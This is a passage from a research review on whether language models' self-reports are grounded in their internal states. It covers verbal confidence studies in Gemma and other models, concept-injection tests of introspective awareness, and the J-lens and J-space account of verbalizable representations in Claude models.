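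This result alone rules out only a readout of the first token's probabilities. The probabilities of later tokens come from states within the answer, and steering the answer's last token did change the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues therefore also compared the ratings with six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and minimum. Together, these explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Adding the newline state at layer 40 explained a further 38%, so the ratings depend on more than how probable the answer's tokens were. However, the summaries cover only the answer that Gemma wrote, so part of the 38% could reflect the probabilities it gave to other answers.

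A richer signal isn't necessarily more accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Gemma's confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for its average token probability.

The evaluation contains information that token probabilities don't. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its answers again and asked whether they were correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. Token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers it would reject (an AUROC of 0.48), while its earlier confidence ratings scored 0.74. A classifier using the newline state scored 0.96, so the model's stated confidence leaves out much of the information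 in that state.

For trivia questions in Gemma, then, stated confidence is a grounded report because it depends on a stored internal state. That state is an evaluation made alongside the answer, not the process that chose the answer. These experiments therefore give some support for reading "I'm fairly sure" as a report of the evaluation, but none for an added explanation such as "because I remembered it clearly".

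### What the stored state evaluates

A model doesn't need to have produced an answer itself to evaluate it. Kumaran and colleagues pasted Gemma's answers into a new prompt, which is reasonable because a transformer computes the same states for the same text whether it wrote the text or is reading it. But this also means the model could evaluate someone else's answer in much the same way. In the error-detection study, Gemma was better at spotting wrong answers it hadn't generated, which isn't surprising because a model's own errors are the ones that seem plausible to it. Its sensitivity (a score where 0 means it can't tell right answers from wrong ones) was 1.67 for its own answers and between 2.57 and 5.08 for answers the researchers supplied, depending on how implausible they were.

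Stated confidence is therefore only a limited report on a single run. It indicates whether the answer seems to fit the question, but not much about what happened while the model was answering. It may also depend on whether the model appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared confidence in the same answer when it appeared in the model's message and in the user's. It concluded that models are overconfident in their own responses, which suggests that the rating doesn't depend only on how well the answer fits the question.

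A model's reported confidence may be closer to a willingness to stand by its answer than to an estimate of whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Reported confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities showed no such gap. In Gemma 4 31B, the model's internal state after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66, although the model had not been told about the decision at that point.

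Stated confidence should predict a model's decision somewhat better than it predicts correctness, because the decision depends on the model's own states while correctness also depends on the world. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder predicted the decision (a median of 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (0.49). Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the model's evidence, but this result is hard to explain if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of being right.

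### Components that raise confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, give a less flattering account of stated confidence. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then had the models rate their answers from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they compared the original prompt with one where the right answer replaced the model's own. Their measure of confidence uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

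score = average logit of high ratings (70 to 99) − average logit of low ratings (0 to 30)

They then used a form of attribution patching to find which connections between components affected this score at the final position, where the model states its rating. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions. Removing the top 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, reduced the score by 74% to 79%.

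The effect of these components depended little on whether the answer was correct. In one case, Qwen gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect" when the right answer was "politician". Across such cases, inserting the right answer lowered the score by an average of 8.50, compared with 7.71 for a plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", and 8.68 for something unrelated, such as "board game". The top ten components were also much the same whichever kind of answer was inserted. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence is in what it said rather than in what is true.

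The choice of cases limits this conclusion. The researchers selected wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply reduced confidence, so the model rated its error well above the right answer. An evaluation based on mistaken knowledge would also produce this drop. In the opposite cases, where inserting the truth increased confidence, none of the top ten components were the same, so the models may have other components that respond to the truth when the models recognise it. Still, an evaluation of fit should score "politician" above "board game" even if both score low, so the near-equal drops in confidence are some evidence for a cruder preference for the model's own answer.

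Reducing the contribution of the top ten components improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. On one set of questions, the average gap between the two fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. But when a model is badly overconfident, lowering all its ratings will improve calibration even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result is good evidence that the components control the level of confidence, but much weaker evidence about what information they use.

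### Components shared by accuracy and predicted confidence

An earlier study, *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025), seems to conflict with this. It found that largely the same parts of a model are responsible for the accuracy of its answers and for its uncertainty. The study covered eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on questions that require recalling facts. For each question, the researchers sampled 32 answers and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict the share that would be correct.

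They then hid the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", and restored the model's original state at one location at a time. If accuracy and confidence depend on the same locations, each restoration should recover the same share of both:

(m_restored − m_hidden) / (m_normal − m_hidden) = (p_restored − p_hidden) / (p_normal − p_hidden)

Here m is the probability of the right answer's first token and p is the probe's prediction. In most cases, this equation's predictions explained more than 60% of the variation in m. In another test, the researchers removed one layer's attention or MLP output at a time. The match between the two effects was less close, but it was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

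However, the probe's prediction is not the model's stated confidence. The probe reads the last layer at the end of the question, and the model converts that same state into the first token of its answer. Anything that damages this state can affect both the probe's prediction and the answer, so the method almost guarantees some overlap. A useful comparison would be a probe for some other property, such as whether the answer is a person or a place.

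The probe also reads the position just before the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues found that intervening didn't change stated confidence. The model's state at this position contains useful information about accuracy, but Gemma's stated confidence mostly comes from elsewhere. Other evidence also suggests that the first-order signal is informative. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had models make simple visual judgements, such as which of two patches had higher contrast. A model was more likely to be right when the difference between the two answers' logits was large, even among equally difficult pictures. When it made a mistake on an easy picture, the difference was small. We would expect both results if the difference in logits measures the evidence behind the choice.

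The three main studies are compatible because they measured different things at different stages.

| Study | What it measured | Where | Relation to producing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teplica and colleagues | A probe's prediction of accuracy | Just before the answer | Largely the same components |
| Kumaran and colleagues | The model's own rating | After the answer, then where it states the rating | A separate evaluation of the finished answer |
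| Zhao and colleagues | Preference for high ratings over low ones | Where it states the rating | Little overlap with components that retrieve the fact |

For the last row, Zhao and colleagues compared the components behind Qwen's confidence with those behind its factual answers to the same questions. The two top-ten lists shared three components, giving a Jaccard index of 0.18.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about how good the reports are. Kumaran and colleagues describe a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe something closer to a default of high confidence. Both could be right if the reported rating combines the stored evaluation with a constant upward push from late components. The balance could also depend on the model, since Gemma 3 27B is about nine times as large as the models in the main experiments of *Wired for Overconfidence*. Making all three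 measurements on one model would help settle this.

### Informative states and uninformative ratings

A model's stated confidence can carry almost no information about whether its answers are right, even when its internal states and token probabilities carry much more. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, barely better than guessing. Probes on its internal states scored between 0.62 and 0.84, and a measure of how spread out its token probabilities were scored 0.70.

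In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found one direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations that tracked how often the model got a question right and another that tracked the confidence it stated. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This suggests separate signals, but one could still influence the other, because even weakly related directions can be nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The directions also came from different prompts. The model stated its confidence without first answering, so it had no finished answer to evaluate. When one prompt asked for both an answer and a rating, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63.

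A model's confidence rating doesn't necessarily depend on its written reasoning either. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) hid increasing amounts of the reasoning from models that process both images and text before they stated their confidence. Confidence fell only modestly when 75% of the reasoning was hidden, and rose again when all of it was. In Magistral, by contrast, information about confidence built up over the reasoning, though the Magistral experiments didn't test hiding the reasoning gradually.

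Fine-tuning can make the stated number more informative. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each training question ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. The planned version used only questions where the most common answer was correct, so nearly all of its examples had high confidence, and the AUROC of the model's ratings fell to 0.51. An unplanned second attempt included questions that the model usually got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. Training on the same confidence values shuffled among the questions gave 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. The retrained model used almost only two ratings, 5% and 95%. Training also changed how it answered, and its accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The experiment doesn't show whether the new ratings draw on the internal signals that the probes had found.

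## Detecting and naming a concept planted in the model's activations

In concept injection, researchers add a pattern with a known meaning to the model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything, so they know in advance what a correct report would be. When a model rates its confidence, by contrast, researchers have to work out which internal state the rating should match.

### How researchers plant a concept

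Jack Lindsey introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. To get a pattern for bread, Lindsey gave a Claude model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, just before the reply. Subtracting the average for 100 other words removes whatever all such prompts have in common:

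v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h over 100 other words

Lindsey then added this vector at the same layer during a different conversation, multiplied by a strength α:

new state = normal state + α · v(bread)

In that conversation, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials. It is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model replies.

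This design deals with causal bypassing better than fine-tuning does. Injection doesn't change the model's weights and lasts for only one conversation, so it can't store a separate description of the state as fine-tuning can. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model can't have learned the right answer beforehand or read it in the text. A bypass is still possible if the vector simply makes the model more likely to answer "yes", and much of the later work tests for this.

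A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before, or at the same time as, it named the concept. A model that named the concept first might have inferred the injection from its own words, for example after the vector made it start writing about bread.

### What Claude models noticed

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. No publicly released Claude model reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1's reports of a thought were therefore good evidence of an injection, but little could be concluded when it reported none. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors worked much less well, leading it to report a thought in only 9 of 100 trials even when they were as large as a strong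 concept injection.

The model needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Successful replies also contained details that nobody can check. One described the injected thought as "overly intense", a detail the model may have made up to fit the prompt.

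A second experiment tested whether models confuse an injected concept with text they are reading. Lindsey injected the vector for a concept, such as bread, over the words of an unrelated sentence. In separate prompts, he asked the model to repeat the sentence and to say what word it thought about while reading it. All the models answered both correctly at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since different attention heads could retrieve the sentence and the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adapts the test to models that process images. On its main measure, a model succeeds only if it names the injected concept as a thought and doesn't give it as the main object in the picture.

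### Did you mean to say that?

The third experiment is closer to ordinary self-report because the question is about something the model has apparently just done. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the model's answer for it. For example, the answer to a sentence about a crooked painting was "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the answer an accident.

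Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the bread vector added over the sentence, before the forced answer. The model more often said it had meant to say "bread". Adding the vector over the later question instead didn't have a similar effect. The model apparently compared the word with its internal state from before the word appeared, and didn't just judge from the text whether "bread" was a sensible answer.

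The model's judgement that it had intended the word depended on an earlier internal state, but its explanation of why bread had come to mind was confabulated. Injection worked best here at a layer just over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect, which suggests that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

### The circuit behind a detection

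Outsiders can't examine Claude's weights, so later studies used open models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection in Gemma 3 27B, injecting 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The circuit they describe has a default answer of "No" that an injection can switch off:

1. The injected vector activates features that they call evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each responds more strongly as the injection grows in one particular direction. There are hundreds of thousands of them. Some are specific to a subject, such as geological terms for granite, while others respond to things like interjections.
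2. The evidence carriers suppress a second group of features, the gates, in layers 45 to 61. Gates are most active when nobody has injected anything, and they push the model towards "No".
3. With the gates suppressed, the model can report an injected thought.

Macar and colleagues returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection, the model reported one up to 25.1% of the time. The features that push most strongly towards "Yes" had no meaningful effect in either test.

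The evidence for the first step is less direct. Returning all the evidence carriers to normal roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, so they help suppress it. But returning only the top-ranked ones to normal reduced detection only modestly, presumably because many others carry similar information.

The ability appears to come from training after the initial next-token stage. Before that later training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Fine-tuning on the better replies alone didn't produce it. Macar and colleagues don't know why the comparison matters.

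### Noticing without knowing what

Detecting an injected concept and naming it depend mostly on different components of a model. In Gemma, detection was best when the concept was injected in the middle layers, while naming kept improving for injections in later layers. To measure naming separately, Macar and colleagues began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then let the model fill in the concept.

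A model may be able to complete such a sentence without having noticed anything, because the vector makes the concept's name a more likely next word. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports an example from two models that aren't standard transformers. With "lightning" injected and the "yes" supplied, both models ranked "lightning" as the most likely next word, up from below 18,000th place.

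Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is wrong without detecting what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whereas we would expect guesses related to the right answer if it had partial access to the concept. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", and the remaining guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

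The timing of Qwen's guesses also suggests that it says "apple" by default unless the continuing injection eventually pushes it towards the right word. Its wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came later, after around 43 words for one of the layers tested.

Several interventions affected noticing and naming to different degrees. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept word in one intervention and stopped injecting before the reply began in another. The last row of the table comes from *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, in which Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained an adapter for reporting whether an injection was present.

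| Intervention | Effect on noticing | Effect on naming |
|---|---|---|
| Returning the gates to normal (Gemma 3 27B) | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | Fell from 57.7% to 46.2% with the "yes" supplied |
| Putting the concept word in an earlier reply (Qwen3-235B) | Rose by at most 11.4 points | Rose by at most 17.7 points |
| Ending the injection before the reply (Qwen3-235B) | Changed little | Fell sharply for injections in later layers |
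| Training on detection alone (Gemma 3 27B) | Reached 100%, with no false positives | Rose from 0% to 2.6% |

The weak overlap between detection and naming matters because a single sentence can contain two reports with different sources. When a model outputs "I detect an injected thought about bread", the claim of detection may be based on actual detection of the injection, while the word "bread" comes from the vector's direct effect on the output. In that case, correct detection is no reason to trust the name the model gives.

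"Content-agnostic" is a little too strong as a description of the whole process, though. Gemma's detection rate depended heavily on the injected concept, ranging from 97% for trees to 0% for monuments. The content affects how well the circuit responds, even if the resulting "yes" contains little information about which concept was injected.

### A general shift towards "yes"

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) found that a general shift toward answering "yes" fully explained apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. With strong injections at the first layer, the model seemed to detect them with 97.3% accuracy. But at that layer, injections raised the score for "yes" by 3.19 on the question about injection and by 3.22 on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the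 two increases correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same problem in this model but notes that larger models may not have it.

In a similar control, Lindsey had found that the same concept vectors didn't make Claude more likely to answer yes to 20 unrelated questions, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. This is good evidence against a general shift toward yes, but a model is also hard to shift when it is certain of its answer. Lederman and Mahowald therefore used questions closer to the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, Qwen still reported injections into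 itself more often than it said yes to any of these questions, so the bias explains some of those reports but not all of them.

The circuit in Gemma doesn't fully settle whether detection is more than a bias toward answering "yes". For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts A and B, both of the vectors A − B and B − A triggered detection. A push along a single "yes" direction could explain at most one of the two, so this rules out the simplest kind of bias. But many of the gates also respond to negative answers in general, so a large disturbance in any direction might weaken "No" as an answer to other questions too, which only control questions can rule out.

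The vector may also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and the model may claim to detect a thought because that lets it bring bread up. Consistent with this, Thompson and colleagues found in pilot tests that detection was considerably less common when they asked for a one-word answer. But when Lindsey gave Opus 4.1 a way to talk about a concept of its choice after answering no, it still detected 18% of injections. Models also still detected injections at a moderate rate when Macar and colleagues told them that mentioning any concept would count against them.

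### Finding where the disturbance is

Researchers can avoid the shift towards "yes" by asking the model where the injection is. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences and injected a concept into one of them. The model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, where guessing would get 10%. It could also tell, with up to 83% accuracy, which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The model could do neither when the concept was injected after the early layers, probably because too few layers were left to turn the disturbance into an answer.

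This shows that the model is sensitive to internal changes, but the explanation may be ordinary. Right after an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the affected sentence. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same general mechanisms that process normal text.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the objection that models may detect anything odd, including an odd prompt. This also applies to Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues traced the circuit, because it too failed to distinguish injections from instructions to be obsessed with a concept. Some evidence suggests that not every oddity has the same effect. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, three smaller models were asked to locate an injection among ten positions. When the researchers put the concept words themselves at those positions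 and injected nothing, the models rarely picked them out. The circuit in Gemma might still respond to both injections and odd prompts, since nobody has traced its response to an odd prompt in the same detail.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues used a stricter version of the test in *Latent Introspection* (February 2026). They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. The earlier reply was already fixed, so the model could detect the injection only from the internal states that remained at earlier token positions.

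By default, the model answered no, and an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers also converted the residual stream at intermediate layers into next-word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. In these readings, an injection made "yes" much more likely, with the largest increase around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but its probability then dropped sharply in the final two or three layers.

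Some of this signal reached the output after Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document arguing that models can access their earlier states. The probability of "yes" then rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The effect of such a document depends on the model, and in Llama 3.3 70B it reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Telling Qwen, wrongly, that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as the true description, so Qwen probably couldn't tell what kind of intervention had taken place.

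The model's internal states also contained information about which concept had been injected. The researchers had the model choose the concept from a shuffled list of nine and again read its answer from intermediate layers. In the best case, its choices provided 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. It nearly always identified programming but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection's effects can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

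Macar and colleagues found two ways to make Gemma report more of what it could detect. One was to remove the activation directions that lead it to refuse requests, on the theory that refusal training also teaches a model to deny having internal states. At a weaker injection strength than in the circuit experiments, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The rate of both detecting and correctly naming a concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, so the share of detections with a correct name changed little, from 43% to 38%.

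The false positives would matter more outside the laboratory. Half of the trials in the experiment had an injection, so about 90% of the altered model's reports of an injection would be right. If only one conversation in 100 had an injection, the same detection and false-positive rates would make about 92% of those reports false alarms.

The other way was to train a single vector and add it to the activations on every trial. On 100 concepts that hadn't appeared in training, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and correct naming after detection by 54.7, without adding false positives. Because the vector is the same whether or not a concept has been injected, it can't distinguish the two cases by itself, so the rest of the network must already have been able to. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive when it has something to report.

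### From planted concepts to ordinary answers

Better detection doesn't seem to bring broader self-knowledge. Thompson and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma to name injected concepts, and it correctly named 84.6% of new ones. They then asked it whether the injected concept was living or nonliving, without naming the concept. When they injected "popes", it answered "Popes". It called "concrete", "symbols" and "spears" living, as did the untrained model. This was a very small test, but a model that could use the concept internally should be able to answer such questions. Neither kind of training significantly improved the model's ability to keep a given word active internally while copying an unrelated sentence.

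A model may fail to report some injected states even when they affect its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain, which changed what the model did and could still be decoded where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, its reporting rate almost never exceeded the rate in matched controls, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

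Injection experiments show that a report can depend on an internal state through an internal path, but not that a model can describe how it reached an ordinary answer. Developers don't inject concepts during normal training or use, so a circuit that responds when activations don't fit their context may have nothing to respond to then. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, it computes a rough estimate and the exact last digit as part of its usual processing, so detecting a disturbance wouldn't help it report either one. It would need to represent which steps it had used and how they combined, but injection experiments test only whether a model can detect and name a foreign concept.

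## Internal representations that are available for report

To explain an ordinary answer, a model must do more than notice a planted concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) propose that Anthropic's Claude models use a small set of representations for both silent reasoning and verbal report, and that most other processing bypasses this set. If they are right, whether a model can accurately describe a step depends on whether that step uses these representations.

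The proposal borrows from global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes conscious in the brain. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory and explain it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel without awareness, such as those that recognise faces or parse sentences. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many processors can read. These include the processors for speech, so a person can talk about the information as well as reason with it. The theory is about access to information, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

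### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either next or later on. They call their tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It works in four steps:

1. Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it spreads through the later layers and alters the last layer's stream, both at that position and, through attention, at later ones.
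2. Calculate the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It gives the change in each number of the last layer's stream for a tiny change in each number of h.
3. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages resembling the model's training text:

   J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all passages

4. Multiply an activation by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step, in which the matrix W_U converts the stream into a score for every token:

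   lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The highest-ranked tokens are the words that the activation would make the model more likely to say, on average across contexts. Averaging matters because the derivative in any one passage mixes a general tendency to say "spider" with how the model uses the concept of spiders in that passage.

Including later positions also helps, because a model can represent a word well before it is likely to say it. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A model reading "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" recalls basketball at the word "Jordan". "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word at that point, but it might well come up later.

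Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read intermediate layers as if each were the last, which amounts to leaving out J_ℓ. The J-lens corrects for changes between layers in how the model represents information. It was better at finding known intermediate concepts on all six sets of prompts Gurnee and colleagues tried.

### The J-space

Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

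The J-space component typically accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations. Its content seems meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers the lists of words are mostly noise, and in later layers they mainly predict the next token.

To change one concept into another, the researchers measure how much of each concept's vector is in an activation and exchange the two amounts:

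h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V contains the two vectors, c contains the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it will contain 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap, with everything else unchanged.

### Changing a report and holding a concept in mind

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "soccer", the J-lens ranked "Soccer" highly. When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

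This is fairly weak evidence that the model reported an earlier thought, because it might have chosen the sport only when it had to name one. A version of concept injection better separates the thought from the answer. The researchers added the J-lens vector for a concept, such as lightning, while the model read a question about injected thoughts. In most trials, the model later named the concept when describing the thought it had detected, and in the lightning example the word didn't appear earlier in the reply.

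Models can also put concepts into the J-space on request. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. Without an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared.

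Some of this is priming rather than control. A concept appeared in the J-space nearly as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to think about it. It appeared much less often, but still sometimes, when the prompt said it was irrelevant.

### Changing a silent step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one hidden step, such swaps made the corresponding answer the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

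Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the "ant" vector simply contained some of the answer "6", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

The same representation can also feed several operations. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit would have changed at most one answer. These swaps worked much less consistently outside geography, succeeding in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with small numbers.

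### Which abilities use the J-space

In some tasks, a model uses a piece of information without using its J-space representation. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model read the question. In another experiment, the model had to use the number of characters in a line, and they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

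| Task | Was the information in the J-space? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | "Spanish" became "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Gabriel García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None: the model still wrote Spanish |
| State the length of a line | Yes | 46 became 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F became S |
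| Break a new line at the right width | No | None |

The language experiment meets much of the test for a shared representation, because one change moved both a report and an inference in the same direction, even though the model made them in response to separate prompts. But after the swap the model would also call the passage French while continuing it in Spanish, so its report no longer matched the language it was writing in. The model was also reporting a fact about the text rather than how it had processed the text.

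The researchers then removed the J-space more generally, taking out the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. But it could still judge sentiment, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On school maths problems, removal did much less damage when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

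The evidence suggests that a task and its description can share a representation when a step produces a result for some further, flexible use, and that they share much less when the step belongs to a routine process. Gurnee and colleagues call routine steps "automatic", but they can't yet predict which tasks will rely on them. They suggest that not needing the J-space could define automatic processing in a model. Under that definition, it would be circular to explain a failure to report a step by calling the step automatic. The boundary isn't obvious from the tasks either, since removing the J-space largely preserved performance on multiple-choice questions about facts but badly reduced it on trivia questions without options.

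Removing the J-space also made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 describe their stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language, while other disturbances of the same size had little effect. But their language changed in the same way when they described how a person felt while waiting for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general, so this result is little evidence that the models' descriptions of their own experience are grounded.

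### What this predicts for explanations

Gurnee and colleagues did not ask the models to explain how they had reached these answers, but the workspace account predicts that a model that has just answered 8 should be able to use its representation of "spider" when someone asks how it got that answer. The injection experiment supports part of this prediction by showing that content in the J-space at earlier positions can reach a later report. When the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads in the middle band that best relayed J-space content, the rate of reporting injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads in the same layers didn't reduce the rate.

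A correct explanation wouldn't confirm the prediction, because the model could infer "spider" again from "the animal that spins webs" when explaining. A better test would swap in "ant" during one answer and "bee" during another, then stop intervening and ask for an explanation. Both swaps should produce the answer 6, so the visible text would be identical. If the explanations mentioned ants in one case and bees in the other, they would have to depend on the earlier internal state.

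For mental arithmetic, the paper tested the computation but not the explanation. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the J-lens ranking in that order, before the answer 49. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping these values showed that later steps used them:

- Replacing 21 with 63 led to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.
- Replacing 42 with 63 led to 70, which is 63 + 7.
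- Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also led to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space and that only its result enters. The model should therefore be able to report from its own computation that it reached 21 and then 42, but it would have to reconstruct how it added 4 and 17.

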